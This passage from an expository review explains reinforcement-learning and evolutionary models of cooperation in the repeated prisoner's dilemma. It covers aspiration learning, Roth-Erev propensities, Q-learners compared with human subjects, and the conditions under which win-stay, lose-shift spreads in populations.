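The aspiration level matters just as much. As with WSLS, it must lie between P and R for mutual cooperation to be the only outcome that satisfies both players. A level close to R makes cooperation hard to establish because earning R then reinforces it only weakly. With Axelrod's payoffs and a learning rate of 0.5, the chance that two players who each start with a 0.9 probability of cooperating never defect falls from 29 percent at an aspiration level of 2 to 13 percent at 2.5, and to less than 1 in 100,000 at 2.9. A level close to P makes players slow to abandon mutual defection because their payoff then falls only slightly short of what they aspire to.

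If the level lies between S and P, mutual defection is self-reinforcing too. In simulations with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an aspiration level of 0.5 and starting chances of 0.9, about 70 percent of pairs ended in mutual cooperation and 30 percent in mutual defection. The results suggest that only mutual defection survives if players make rare mistakes. One mistaken defection is enough to lead a cooperating pair away from cooperation. If one of two defectors cooperates by mistake, that player earns 0 and both become more inclined to defect. Players with an aspiration level above R never settle on an outcome, because none satisfies both of them.

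Mistakes also disrupt cooperation at an aspiration level of 2, though less severely. When Izquierdo and colleagues made players err once in 1,000 moves, pairs with a learning rate of 0.5 occasionally stopped cooperating but soon resumed. Pairs with a rate of 0.25 usually took many rounds to cooperate again.

### Aspirations that follow experience

Someone who has earned 3 every round for a long time will probably not remain satisfied with anything above 2. A simple way to model this is to update the aspiration level after each round:

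new A = λ·A + (1 − λ)·payoff.

The closer λ is to 1, the more slowly aspirations change. Changing aspirations could undermine cooperation in two ways. Players who always defect may come to see a payoff of 1 as good enough, and players who always cooperate may come to expect a payoff of 3 and no longer find it very rewarding.

Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) showed that cooperation can persist despite both problems. Their players switch actions only when a payoff falls below their aspiration level, and the probability of switching depends on the shortfall. They always repeat an action that meets their aspirations, so even the smallest win keeps them cooperating. Aspirations adjust toward the payoffs players receive, but also shift at random occasionally. If they adjust slowly enough and the random shifts are rare enough, both players eventually cooperate most of the time.

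Slow adjustment helps players return to cooperation after mutual defection. Suppose two long-term cooperators with an aspiration level of 3 begin defecting against each other. If λ is 0.99, their aspirations are still 2.81 after ten rounds of defection, so both remain dissatisfied and keep trying something else until they happen to cooperate at the same time. If λ is 0.5, their aspirations have dropped to 1.002 and they have almost no reason to switch.

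Random shifts in aspiration levels can help players who have settled for mutual defection. If one player's level rises above 1, the payoff from mutual defection, that player may try cooperating. The other then earns 5 and begins to expect more. When they return to mutual defection, neither is satisfied with it.

Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994), in *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games*, looked for realistic aspirations instead of modeling how aspirations change. They required each player's aspiration to equal the average payoff that the player earns in the long run when two Bush-Mosteller learners with those aspirations play each other. The players also occasionally forget what they have learned and start again with random probabilities of choosing each action. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation always meets the requirement on aspirations.

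The process they describe resembles the way two WSLS players recover from a defection. One player's defection makes both more inclined to defect, and the disappointing payoff from mutual defection then pushes both back towards cooperation. An observer may think they are deliberately punishing each other, although neither is thinking about the other's behaviour.

This works because the same two players stay together. In a large population with random partners, the exploited player's change of behaviour affects someone else, so the defector keeps the gain. But some cooperation may survive if aspirations follow the population's average payoff. *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma* (Vega-Redondo and Palomino, 1999) studies such a population, in which everyone has the same aspiration level and dissatisfied players switch actions faster the further they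 fall below it.

A rough calculation shows how partial cooperation can arise. With Axelrod's payoffs, the average in a mixed population lies between 1 and 3. Cooperators who meet defectors and defectors who meet each other both earn less than the average, so they start to switch to the other action. If they switch at a rate proportional to their shortfall, the switches in each direction balance when about 31 percent of players cooperate.

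Two players can remain stuck in mutual defection even when their aspirations adjust. In *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games*, Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001) model players who keep their aspirations fixed for many games and then adjust them towards the average payoff. A pair of actions can last if it gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves and no other pair would make one better off without hurting the other. Mutual cooperation meets these conditions. A strict Nash equilibrium can also last if neither player would be hurt by the other's departure from it. This holds for mutual defection, since a defector gains when the other player cooperates. Whether the players end up cooperating or defecting can therefore depend on their initial aspirations.

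### Roth and Erev's propensities

Alvin Roth and Ido Erev wanted a model that reflected another regularity from psychology, that people usually learn quickly at first and more slowly later. In the basic model from *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Roth and Erev, 1995), each player has a number called a propensity for each strategy. The player adds each payoff to the propensity of the strategy that earned it, and chooses each strategy with probability proportional to its propensity.

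Suppose the two strategies are to cooperate and to defect, and both propensities start at 5. If the player cooperates and earns 3, the propensity to cooperate becomes 8 and the chance of cooperating becomes 8/13, or 0.615. If both propensities had started at 50, the same payoff would have raised the chance only from 0.5 to 0.515. The initial total, which Roth and Erev call the strength of the propensities, controls how fast the player learns at first. They set it at 10 in their main simulations.

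They also tried three additions to the basic model:

- **A cutoff** removes any strategy whose probability falls below a small value, which they set at 0.01.
- **Experimentation** gives a fraction ε of each payoff to similar strategies, so that a player continues to try them. Roth and Erev used values of 0.05 and 0.1. In a game with two actions and ε = 0.1, their rule would give 95 percent of each payoff to the action taken and 5 percent to the other.
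- **Forgetting** reduces all propensities by a fraction φ after each round. This doesn't immediately change the probabilities, but it stops the total from growing indefinitely. If a player earns 3 a round and φ is 0.001, the value they used, the total levels off near 3,000. With φ = 0.1 it would level off at 27, and recent payoffs would matter far more.

Players in the model need to observe only their own payoffs. Roth and Erev designed it for three experimental games in which subjects couldn't see one another's full strategies, including a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Like the experimental subjects, the model converged quickly towards the standard theoretical prediction in some games but not in the bargaining game. Erev and Roth (1998) later found in *Predicting How People Play Games* that even a one-parameter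 version predicted behaviour better than equilibrium theory in games where the only equilibrium requires players to randomise. Adding forgetting and experimentation to the model improved the predictions further.

These successes don't automatically carry over to the prisoner's dilemma, because the basic model has no aspiration level, so every positive payoff strengthens the action that earned it. If a learner starts with a propensity of 5 for each action, one round of mutual defection lowers its chance of cooperating from 0.5 to 5/11, or 0.455, whereas the same outcome raised the Bush-Mosteller learner's chance from 0.5 to 0.583. A payoff of 0 from cooperating with a defector leaves the propensities unchanged. Defectors can therefore become more and more settled in mutual defection, since its low payoff never discourages them from defecting.

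The model also requires nonnegative payoffs, since a large enough loss could make a propensity negative. To use it for the donation game, a researcher must add a constant to all the payoffs. This constant doesn't affect the game's equilibria, but it changes how players learn, because a larger constant makes every action more rewarding.

### Credit for actions not taken

People who cooperate and earn 3 may notice that they could have earned 5 by defecting. Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho allow for this in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games* (1999). Their players keep a score, or attraction, for each action and choose actions with higher scores more often. After each round, they update every score:

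new attraction = (φ × old weight × old attraction + credit) / new weight.

The action taken receives its full payoff as credit, and any other action receives δ times what it would have earned against the other player's actual move. So δ measures how much attention a player pays to missed payoffs. Here φ is the share of old attractions that survives each round, so a lower φ means faster forgetting, the reverse of its meaning in Roth and Erev's model.

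The weight measures accumulated experience, and its new value is ρ times the old one plus 1. When ρ is 0, the weight stays at 1 and attractions are running totals. When ρ equals φ, attractions are weighted averages. The model therefore includes both simple reinforcement learning, in which δ and ρ are 0, and a form of belief learning, in which δ is 1 and ρ equals φ. Belief learners act as if they were predicting the other player's next move from past moves and valuing each action accordingly. When Camerer and Ho fitted the model to three sets of experimental data, they generally estimated δ at about 0.5 and φ between 0.8 and 1.

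With δ = 0.5 and Axelrod's payoffs, the credits in the prisoner's dilemma are:

| Last round | Credit to cooperating | Credit to defecting |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 3 | 2.5 |
| CD | 0 | 0.5 |
| DC | 1.5 | 5 |
| DD | 0 | 1 |

Cooperating earns more credit than defecting only after mutual cooperation, and this advantage disappears when δ exceeds 0.6. Players who give full weight to missed payoffs always give defecting more credit. They correctly calculate what defecting would have earned in the last round, but ignore how the other player would have responded later.

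These players also need more information than Bush-Mosteller or Roth-Erev learners. They must either see the other player's move and know the payoff table, or be told what payoff the other action would have given. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* studies a prediction task in which people find out after each guess what the other guess would have earned, so they can discover the better option without trying it.

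*Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games* (2007) tests a later version of the model on seven games. This version has fewer parameters to estimate. For instance, the weight on missed payoffs can fall as players learn to ignore inferior alternatives. The self-tuning version predicted behaviour in new games as well as the original model did.

### What players cannot learn from bare actions

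When these models are applied to the moves C and D, a player learns only how often to cooperate and cannot learn the rule "cooperate if the other player did". That rule requires at least two separate probabilities of cooperating, one for use after the other player cooperates and one for use after the other player defects. A Bush-Mosteller learner has only one, which it updates after every payoff.

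A game against a tit-for-tat player illustrates the problem. Suppose the learner starts with a 0.5 chance of cooperating and defects while the other player cooperates. The payoff of 5 lowers the learner's chance of cooperating to 0.25. In the next round the learner happens to cooperate, but the tit-for-tat player defects in response to the earlier defection. The learner earns 0, and its chance of cooperating falls further, to 0.167, even though its earlier defection caused the low payoff.

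According to Izquierdo and colleagues, this is why earlier reinforcement models failed to explain how many people learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They cite work from 2001 in which Erev and Roth let players learn about whole strategies, such as tit-for-tat, as well as single moves. Suppose a player has propensities of 50 each for tit-for-tat and always defecting, and meets only tit-for-tat players in ten-round games. Playing tit-for-tat earns 30 points, which raises the chance of using it again to 0.615. Always defecting earns 14 points, which raises its chance to 0.561. Always defecting is reinforced less because its payoff now includes the later rounds, in which the other player defects in return. But players can learn to use only the strategies that the researcher has listed in advance.

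Another solution is to let players learn a separate value for each action in each situation, as in Q-learning, which also takes later payoffs into account.

A player who learns only about the actions themselves, rather than rules for responding to others, can still appear to respond to what others do. After cooperating, the Bush-Mosteller learner who started with a 0.5 probability of cooperating cooperates again with probability 0.583 if the other player cooperated and 0.333 if the other defected. After defecting, the learner is less likely to cooperate if the other player cooperated (0.25) than if the other defected (0.583). Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016) argue in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* that reinforcement learning can explain why people in group experiments often cooperate more when others have done so. In the "moody" version of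 this behaviour, people's response to others also depends on whether they themselves cooperated in the last round.

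## What Q-learning agents end up playing, and how it compares with people

Q-learners can respond differently depending on whether their partner just cooperated or defected, and they can learn that defecting now lowers their payoffs in later rounds. Economists study Q-learners partly because companies let algorithms set prices, and customers pay more if competing algorithms learn to cooperate.

### A value for each action in each situation

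A player with a one-round memory can be in four situations: CC, CD, DC and DD. With two actions in each, a Q-learner keeps eight numbers, called Q-values. Each estimates the total payoff from taking one action in one situation and the best actions afterwards, when every round counts δ times as much as the one before. The table below shows Q-values a learner might have partway through learning, with payoffs of T = 50, R = 48, P = 25 and S = 12 and δ = 0.9.

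| Last round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 300 | 310 |
| CD | 240 | 260 |
| DC | 235 | 255 |
| DD | 255 | 250 |

The learner usually takes the action with the higher value. Here it cooperates after mutual defection and defects in the other three situations, so its current strategy is (0, 0, 0, 1). With probability ε it explores by picking an action at random.

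After each round, the learner updates one cell, the one for the situation it was in and the action it took:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (payoff + δ × best Q in the next situation).

The learning rate α is the weight on new experience. Suppose α is 0.15, both players defected in the last round (DD), and the learner now cooperates. If the other player cooperates too, the learner earns 48 and moves to CC, where the best action has a value of 310. The value of cooperating after DD rises from 255 to 0.85 × 255 + 0.15 × (48 + 0.9 × 310), or 265.8. If the other player defects, the learner earns 12 and moves to CD, where the best action has a value of 260, so the value of cooperating after DD falls to 253.7. An action gains value only if it turns out better than the old estimate, so that estimate works rather like an aspiration level.

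### Cooperation rates of algorithms and people

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learners with people in 12 versions of the prisoner's dilemma. T, P and S were always 50, 25 and 12, while R was 32, 40 or 48 and δ was 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95.

The researchers trained 1,000 pairs of learners for each version, with a one-round memory and a learning rate of 0.15. The learners began by acting at random, and the exploration rate fell to 59 percent after 1,000 rounds and to about half a percent after 10,000. Training stopped when neither learner's strategy had changed for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. They then measured cooperation over another 1,000 rounds.

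In Düsseldorf and Potsdam, 240 recruited participants played the four versions with the highest values of R and δ, where δ is the chance of another round. They played up to 15 supergames, changing partners after each one. The human data for the other eight versions came from earlier experiments. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves by algorithms and then by people.

| δ | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
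|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 21 | 3 / 45 |
| 0.75 | 0 / 19 | 0.4 / 60 | 31 / 68 |
| 0.9 | 9 / 36 | 39 / 80 | 66 / 89 |
| 0.95 | 38 / 52 | 55 / 83 | 60 / 88 |

People cooperated more than the algorithms in all 12 versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The gap was widest at R = 40 and δ = 0.75, where people cooperated in 60 percent of their moves and the algorithms hardly ever did. In some versions, few pairs of algorithms cooperated at close to the average rate. At R = 40 and δ = 0.9, for example, the standard deviation was 45 percentage points, so most pairs must have cooperated either nearly always or hardly at all.

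People did this with far less practice. The 240 participants made about 183 choices each. They cooperated in 68 to 73 percent of their moves in the first supergame and 86 to 99 percent in the last. Kasberger and colleagues point out that people have been learning to cooperate all their lives, while the algorithms start from scratch.

The algorithms' results also depend on how much they explore. When exploration faded 50 times more slowly and δ was 0.95, they cooperated in about 85 percent of moves at R = 40 and 91 percent at R = 48, slightly more than people. But at R = 40 and δ = 0.9, the slower fading reduced their cooperation from 39 to about 20 percent.

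### The strategies behind the rates

The researchers could read an algorithm's strategy directly from its Q-table, but they had to estimate people's strategies from their moves. They assumed each person followed one of 25 listed strategies with occasional errors, and looked for the mix of strategies that made the observed moves most likely. The next table shows the percentages for the four versions that the new participants played. The human columns include variants with longer memories, such as retaliating only after two defections in a row.

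| Version | Algorithms: WSLS | Algorithms: (0, 0, 0, 1) | Algorithms: tit-for-tat | Algorithms: always defect | People: tit-for-tat family | People: grim family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 40, δ = 0.9 | 18 | 7 | 7 | 43 | 53 | 30 |
| R = 48, δ = 0.9 | 15 | 56 | 8 | 3 | 69 | 17 |
| R = 40, δ = 0.95 | 18 | 9 | 19 | 23 | 83 | 12 |
| R = 48, δ = 0.95 | 10 | 64 | 6 | 3 | 44 | 49 |

Across the four estimates for people, tit-for-tat and grim trigger together account for 83 to 95 percent of strategies, and WSLS accounts for at most 5 percent. The split between tit-for-tat and grim trigger is less certain, because people who cooperate most of the time rarely show how they would respond to a defection.

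The most common strategy among the algorithms at R = 48 was (0, 0, 0, 1), which a player with a fixed aspiration level between R and T would also use. Kasberger and colleagues call it "win-shift, lose-shift". The name is slightly misleading, since a player who earns T by defecting will defect again rather than shift.

Two such players alternate between CC and DD, so they cooperate exactly half the time. At R = 48, the algorithms' cooperation rate fell from 66 to 60 percent when δ rose from 0.9 to 0.95, because more of them learned to alternate. The drop is surprising because a higher δ should make cooperation more attractive. WSLS was more common than alternation only at R = 40. When the algorithms explored at least five times as much, WSLS became their most common strategy across the four versions combined.

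### How two learners get stuck alternating

At R = 48, two players who alternate together between cooperation and defection average 36.5 a round, compared with 48 for steady cooperation. Either player could earn slightly more by always defecting while the other kept alternating, since the defector would earn 50 and 25 in turn, an average of 37.5. Kasberger and colleagues explain why the learners nevertheless settle on alternating.

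Suppose both learners defect in every situation. With δ = 0.9, the value of defecting after DD settles near 25/(1 − 0.9), or 250. If the value of cooperating after DD happens to be higher, a learner will cooperate. A learner who cooperates alone earns only 12 and soon goes back to defecting. But if both switch at about the same time, each earns 48 and the value of cooperating after DD rises. They still defect after CC, which takes them back to DD, and the cycle starts again.

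To find out that defecting after DD would pay more, a learner must compare two sums:

- Cooperating gives 48 + 0.9 × the value of defecting after CC.
- Defecting gives 50 + 0.9 × the value of defecting after DC.

The other player will defect next in either case, so the two values on the right should be equal, at about 359. Defecting would then be worth 2 more than cooperating. But a pair that alternates between CC and DD no longer reaches DC unless someone explores, so the value of defecting after DC may still reflect the early period of constant defection, when it was about 250. As long as that value is more than 2.2 points too low, cooperating after DD looks better.

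The value would have to be 11 points too low at R = 40 and 20 points too low at R = 32. This helps explain why many pairs alternate at R = 48 and few do at lower rewards.

Both learners have to change at once to turn the alternation into steady cooperation, because a learner that cooperates after CC while the other defects earns 12 instead of 25.

### When learners reach win-stay, lose-shift

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that Q-learners that begin by always defecting can pass through alternation and arrive at WSLS. The two players share one Q-table, which is called self-play, so they always change strategy together. In the simplest version of the proof, they never explore, and whether they reach WSLS depends on the table's starting values.

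With R = 48 and δ = 0.9, permanent defection is worth 250, permanent cooperation is worth 480, and alternating between cooperation and defection is worth 359 to a player about to defect. The initial value of cooperating must be between 250 and 359 after DD, and between 359 and 480 after CC. The initial value of defecting after DD must also be lower than that of cooperating after CC.

At first both players defect, and the value of defecting after DD falls towards 250. Once it drops below the value of cooperating after DD, they begin to alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The value of defecting after CC then falls towards 359. When it drops below the value of cooperating after CC, the players cooperate after CC too, which makes their strategy (1, 0, 0, 1). If the value of cooperating after CC had started below 359, they would have kept alternating.

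Bertrand and colleagues proved a less precise result for players that explore a little. If the learning and exploration rates are small enough, the players very probably reach either WSLS or alternation. In their simulations, no pair learned to cooperate when the exploration rate was 0.2. Players that used a small neural network instead of a table also learned WSLS.

Self-play makes the proof possible but removes the main obstacle for separate learners, which is switching at the same time. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge this as their main limitation.

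They also note that only three memory-one strategies can remain stable when both players use them and keep learning: always defect, grim trigger and WSLS. Tit-for-tat can't, because a tit-for-tat opponent will cooperate next whenever you have just cooperated, whether the last round was CC or CD. Your best action is therefore the same after either round, but tit-for-tat cooperates after CC and defects after CD. Some of Kasberger and colleagues' algorithms still ended up with tit-for-tat, presumably because they stopped exploring before they could correct the values for situations they no longer reached.

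WSLS is stable only if δ exceeds (T − R)/(R − P), the same condition that makes a single defection against it unprofitable. Kasberger and colleagues also found that 92 percent of their algorithms always defected at R = 32 and δ = 0.95, even with the most exploration. They find this notable because they take WSLS to be an equilibrium in that game. It can't be one with these payoffs, because a player who defects once gains 18 immediately and loses at most 7 in the next round, however high δ is.

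Theory predicts the algorithms' failure to learn WSLS there. Their failure to learn grim trigger is more surprising, because that strategy can sustain cooperation at R = 32 when δ is at least 0.72. People cooperated in 52 percent of their moves in the same game.

### Learning noise and continued exploration

Starting values mattered much less in Kasberger and colleagues' simulations. Six ways of setting them produced broadly the same strategies, although the most optimistic values raised cooperation at R = 48 and δ = 0.95 from 60 to 75 percent. The learners explored so much at first that experience replaced most of the original values. After 20 updates at a learning rate of 0.15, a cell's starting value keeps about 4 percent of its direct weight.

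Chance events during learning can matter more. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) describes an idealised learner that knows the other player's current strategy exactly and moves towards the best reply to it. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) compares this kind of learning with learning from actual play. It uses a close relative of Q-learning that values the next situation by the action the learner is likely to take there, including exploration, instead of by the best action.

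When both players switched immediately to the best reply, at most 1 in 64 of the possible starting pairs of strategies led to WSLS. When they still had perfect information but adjusted gradually, up to 40 to 50 percent of starting values did. When they had to estimate values from batches of a few thousand rounds, more than 80 percent of pairs reached WSLS. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that random errors in these estimates dislodge pairs from always defect and grim trigger more easily than from WSLS, but they haven't proved it.

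The process was slow, taking on the order of 100,000 rounds when learners updated their values in batches and about a million when they updated them after every round.

Too much exploration makes WSLS unstable. For one of their games, with payoffs of 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.2, they calculate that WSLS is stable only if δ exceeds 0.5 when exploration is extremely rare, 0.6 when the exploration rate is 0.1, and 0.93 when it is 0.3.

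Barfuss and Meylahn's learners mostly reached WSLS, while Kasberger and colleagues' learners mostly alternated at R = 48. A likely reason is that Barfuss and Meylahn's learners never stop exploring, so they keep correcting the values that sustain alternation. Similarly, when Kasberger and colleagues kept the exploration rate at 5 percent or more, cooperation at R = 48 rose to 84 percent for δ = 0.9 and 92 percent for δ = 0.95, and more algorithms learned WSLS or unconditional cooperation. But at R = 40 and δ = 0.9, cooperation fell from 39 to 3 percent. Continued exploration seems to help only where cooperation is already very attractive.

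### Changing partners

In the main comparison, each algorithm kept one partner throughout training, whereas people changed partners after every supergame. Kasberger and colleagues therefore also trained algorithms in groups of ten and reshuffled the pairs after each supergame. Cooperation stayed below 10 percent except at δ = 0.95 with R = 40 or 48. Alternation disappeared, and grim trigger accounted for most of the cooperation that remained.

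Changing partners probably makes alternation harder to learn because cooperating after DD benefits a learner only if its partner also cooperates, and ten learners are unlikely to switch at the same time. Kasberger and colleagues caution that the groups also trained for longer, which may explain part of the difference.

These conditions are closer to those of the human experiments, and they widen the gap in cooperation. The algorithms' strategies look a little more like people's, since both use grim trigger, but the algorithms rarely learned tit-for-tat. When the researchers kept the pairs together and only divided their play into supergames, WSLS and alternation remained the main cooperative strategies.

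### How much information learners need

A learner with a longer memory can use more complex strategies, but it also has more values to learn. It can face four situations if it remembers one round, 16 if it remembers two, and 64 if it remembers three. With the usual amount of exploration, a longer memory mostly lowered cooperation in the four most favourable versions of Kasberger and colleagues' game. At R = 48 and δ = 0.95, the cooperation rate fell from 60 percent with a one-round memory to 46 percent with a three-round memory. But with the most exploration, learners that remembered two rounds cooperated almost all the time at R = 48 when δ was 0.9 or 0.95.

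Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, studied a population of 2,500 learners on a grid. Each learner chose one action per round to play against all its neighbours, and its table had a row for each possible number of cooperating neighbours. The researchers varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 12, and cooperation was highest with three. In a network where a few players had many more connections than the rest, players with four neighbours cooperated most.

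Learners with one neighbour almost always defected. Those with 12 neighbours had 13 situations to learn about, many of which were rare. They never settled on a stable strategy and typically cooperated for only one round at a time. The discount factor δ affected cooperation more than the learning rate did. When δ was 0.7 or lower, cooperation almost vanished, whatever the number of neighbours.

The number of neighbours, which Ku and colleagues interpret as an amount of information, also determines whose moves affect a player's payoff. If a learner has only one neighbour, that neighbour may be responding to someone else, which would leave the learner little reason to reciprocate. The learners also couldn't learn WSLS, because their tables recorded their neighbours' past moves but not their own.

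*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) simulated learners that could choose their partners, and varied how many past moves they remembered and whether they knew who their opponent was. When they didn't know, remembering more moves made no significant difference to mutual cooperation after 200,000 rounds. Knowing the opponent's identity significantly reduced cooperation when learners remembered only one round, but not when they remembered more.

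## Selection in populations and in genetic algorithms

Evolutionary models change the mix of strategies in a population by repeating three steps. Players first play repeated games with each other, which gives each strategy an average payoff in the current population. Strategies that earned more then become more common, through births or copying. Finally, mutation occasionally gives a player a random strategy, which may be new or have died out earlier.

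### The replicator equation and copying rules

The replicator equation describes the second step in an infinitely large population. If a share x of players use a strategy that earns f on average, and the whole population earns f̄ on average, then

rate of change of x = x · (f − f̄).

A strategy spreads if it earns more than the population average and declines if it earns less. The rate at which its share of the population, x, changes is also proportional to x, because a strategy with more users produces more offspring or gives others more people to copy.

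In ten-round games with Axelrod's payoffs, a tit-for-tat player earns 30 points against another tit-for-tat player and 9 against a defector. A defector earns 14 points against a tit-for-tat player and 10 against another defector. If a share x of the population plays tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, tit-for-tat players average 9 + 21x points and defectors average 10 + 4x. These averages are equal when x is 1/17, or about 6 percent. Tit-for-tat takes over the population if its starting share is above that and dies out if it is below.

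The same equation can describe copying. In the model of Martinez-Vaquero, Cuesta and Sánchez (2012), in *Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity*, a randomly chosen player compares payoffs with another and may adopt that player's strategy. The probability of copying is 1/2 if they earned the same, and it rises or falls in proportion to the difference:

probability of copying = 1/2 + (other's payoff − own payoff) / (2 × largest possible difference).

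Suppose two strategies have population shares x and 1 − x and average payoffs f and g. If f is larger than g, users of the second strategy copy the first slightly more often than the reverse. The net flow towards the first strategy is proportional to x(1 − x)(f − g), which equals x(f − f̄), where f̄ is the average payoff in the population. A large population of imitators therefore follows the replicator equation, although nobody is born or dies.

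In a small population, chance also matters. Imhof and colleagues use a standard model, the Moran process. Each player's fitness is a constant background value plus its average payoff. At each step, one player reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. A large background value makes selection weak. If the background value is 10, a player who earns 2 has a fitness of 12 and a player who earns 1 has a fitness of 11, so the first is only 9 percent more likely to reproduce.

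A single mutant in a population of N players eventually either takes over or dies out. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, give the probability that it takes over:

ρ = 1 / (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂⋯r₍N−1₎),

where rᵢ is the fitness of the other players divided by that of the mutants when there are i mutants. If everyone is equally fit, every ratio is 1 and ρ is 1/N. If the mutants are always 10 percent fitter and N is 100, ρ is about 9 percent. Selection favours such a mutant strongly, but it still dies out ten times out of eleven.

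When mutations are very rare, each mutant takes over or disappears before the next one arrives, so the whole population nearly always uses the same strategy. Researchers can then calculate ρ for every pair of strategies and work out the share of time the population spends using each strategy.

### How win-stay, lose-shift replaces tit-for-tat

As Axelrod notes, evolutionary models with mutation soon become too complicated to solve, so researchers have mostly simulated them. In 1993, Nowak and Sigmund simulated competition in mixed populations of probabilistic strategies, with mutation adding new ones, and found that win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) did better than tit-for-tat. They attributed this to WSLS's ability to correct mistakes and exploit unconditional cooperators.

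The second advantage matters because unconditional cooperators can spread in a tit-for-tat population. If nobody makes mistakes, they earn exactly as much as tit-for-tat players, so their numbers can grow by chance. If players make rare mistakes, unconditional cooperators earn more. With Axelrod's payoffs, they average about 3 against tit-for-tat players, who average only 2.25 against each other. Once unconditional cooperators are common, defectors can exploit them and take over. This doesn't happen in a WSLS population, because its members exploit unconditional cooperators.

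Nowak and Sigmund concluded that cooperation in nature may often be based on WSLS. Simulations alone are weak evidence for such a general claim. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, drawing on Sigmund's later assessment, point out that individual runs depend on chance and give few robust predictions.

### The benefit-to-cost threshold

Imhof and colleagues used an exact calculation for the Moran process, instead of simulation, to find which strategy a very large population would use almost all the time if mutations were very rare. The players use a few fixed strategies in an infinitely repeated donation game with rare mistakes.

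| Strategies in the population | Long-run winner |
|---|---|
| Always defect, tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat |
| Always defect, tit-for-tat, always cooperate | Always defect |
| Always defect, WSLS | WSLS if b > 3c, otherwise always defect |
| Always defect, WSLS, always cooperate | WSLS if b > 3c, otherwise always defect |
| All four | WSLS if b > 2c, otherwise always defect |

The threshold of 3 applies when selection is weak. When selection is strong and only always defect and WSLS are present, it rises to about 3.6. The threshold of 2 applies at any strength of selection.

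Two WSLS players each earn b − c a round. When a WSLS player meets a defector, it cooperates every other round, so it averages −c/2 and the defector averages b/2. Two defectors earn nothing. If a share x of the population plays WSLS and the rest defect, the two strategies earn the same when x = c/(b − c), and WSLS declines below that share.

When b = 3c, this critical share is one half. If the benefit is larger, WSLS can take over from a minority, so the population moves from always defect to WSLS more easily than it moves back. When b = 2.5c, the critical share is two thirds, so the move to WSLS is harder than the move back.

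WSLS can replace defectors more easily if tit-for-tat spreads first. In a long game, tit-for-tat players lose almost nothing to defectors, because they stop cooperating after the first round, and they gain when they meet each other. They can therefore replace defectors even if they start in very small numbers. But because of mistakes, tit-for-tat players average only (b − c)/2 per round against each other. A WSLS player earns the same against them but b − c against another WSLS player, so WSLS can then spread. Defectors can't easily return as long as b exceeds 2c, because then a defector earns less against WSLS players than they earn with each other.

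Tit-for-tat thus helps cooperation start but does not last. In numerical results for 10,000 players, with c = 1 and a background fitness of 10, its share never reached 2 percent. Imhof and colleagues also added a generous tit-for-tat strategy that overlooks one defection in ten. The table shows the percentage of time the population spends with each strategy.

| Benefit b | Four strategies: always defect | Four strategies: WSLS | With generous tit-for-tat: always defect | With generous tit-for-tat: WSLS | With generous tit-for-tat: generous tit-for-tat |
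|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 97 | 1 | 36 | 0.4 | 63 |
| 2 | 92 | 6 | 30 | 2 | 67 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 97 | 3 | 94 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Below the threshold, adding one strategy changes the prediction from almost constant defection to cooperation most of the time. The prediction also depends on how generous the generous tit-for-tat players are. When they overlook a third of defections instead of a tenth, their share at b = 1.5 falls from 63 to 4 percent, and the share of always defect returns to 95 percent. One third is exactly 1 − c/b in this game, the level of generosity at which defecting against them no longer lowers a player's payoff. Above the threshold, WSLS wins in every case.

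With Axelrod's payoffs, where mistakes give defectors a slight advantage over WSLS players, always defect wins if those are the only two strategies.

### More strategies and more noise

Imhof and colleagues' result covers a few strategies. Baek and colleagues allowed all 16 memory-one strategies that never randomise, in populations of 100 with a 1 percent error rate. They set the benefit at 1 and varied the cost. If payoffs made no difference, each strategy would have a share of 6.25 percent.

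| Strategy | Share when c = 0.2 | Share when c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| WSLS (1, 0, 0, 1) | 26% | 7.8% |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 11.4% | 6.9% |
| Always defect | 10.9% | 26.6% |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 9.8% | 10.1% |
| Grim trigger (1, 0, 0, 0) | 7.6% | 21.6% |
| Tit-for-tat | 4.7% | 6.6% |

With the low cost, the benefit-to-cost ratio is 5 and WSLS is clearly the most common strategy. But the population still uses other strategies about three quarters of the time, whereas WSLS was almost universal in Imhof and colleagues' calculations. One reason is the larger set of strategies, and another is probably the smaller population, because chance can displace a good strategy more easily in a population of 100 than in one of 10,000. The second most common strategy, (0, 0, 0, 1), is the alternating strategy that many Q-learners settled on.

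With the high cost, the ratio is only 1.67, below both thresholds, and WSLS does barely better than chance. Always defect and grim trigger together account for almost half the time. Grim trigger is grouped with the defectors here because a single mistake leads two players using it to defect against each other.

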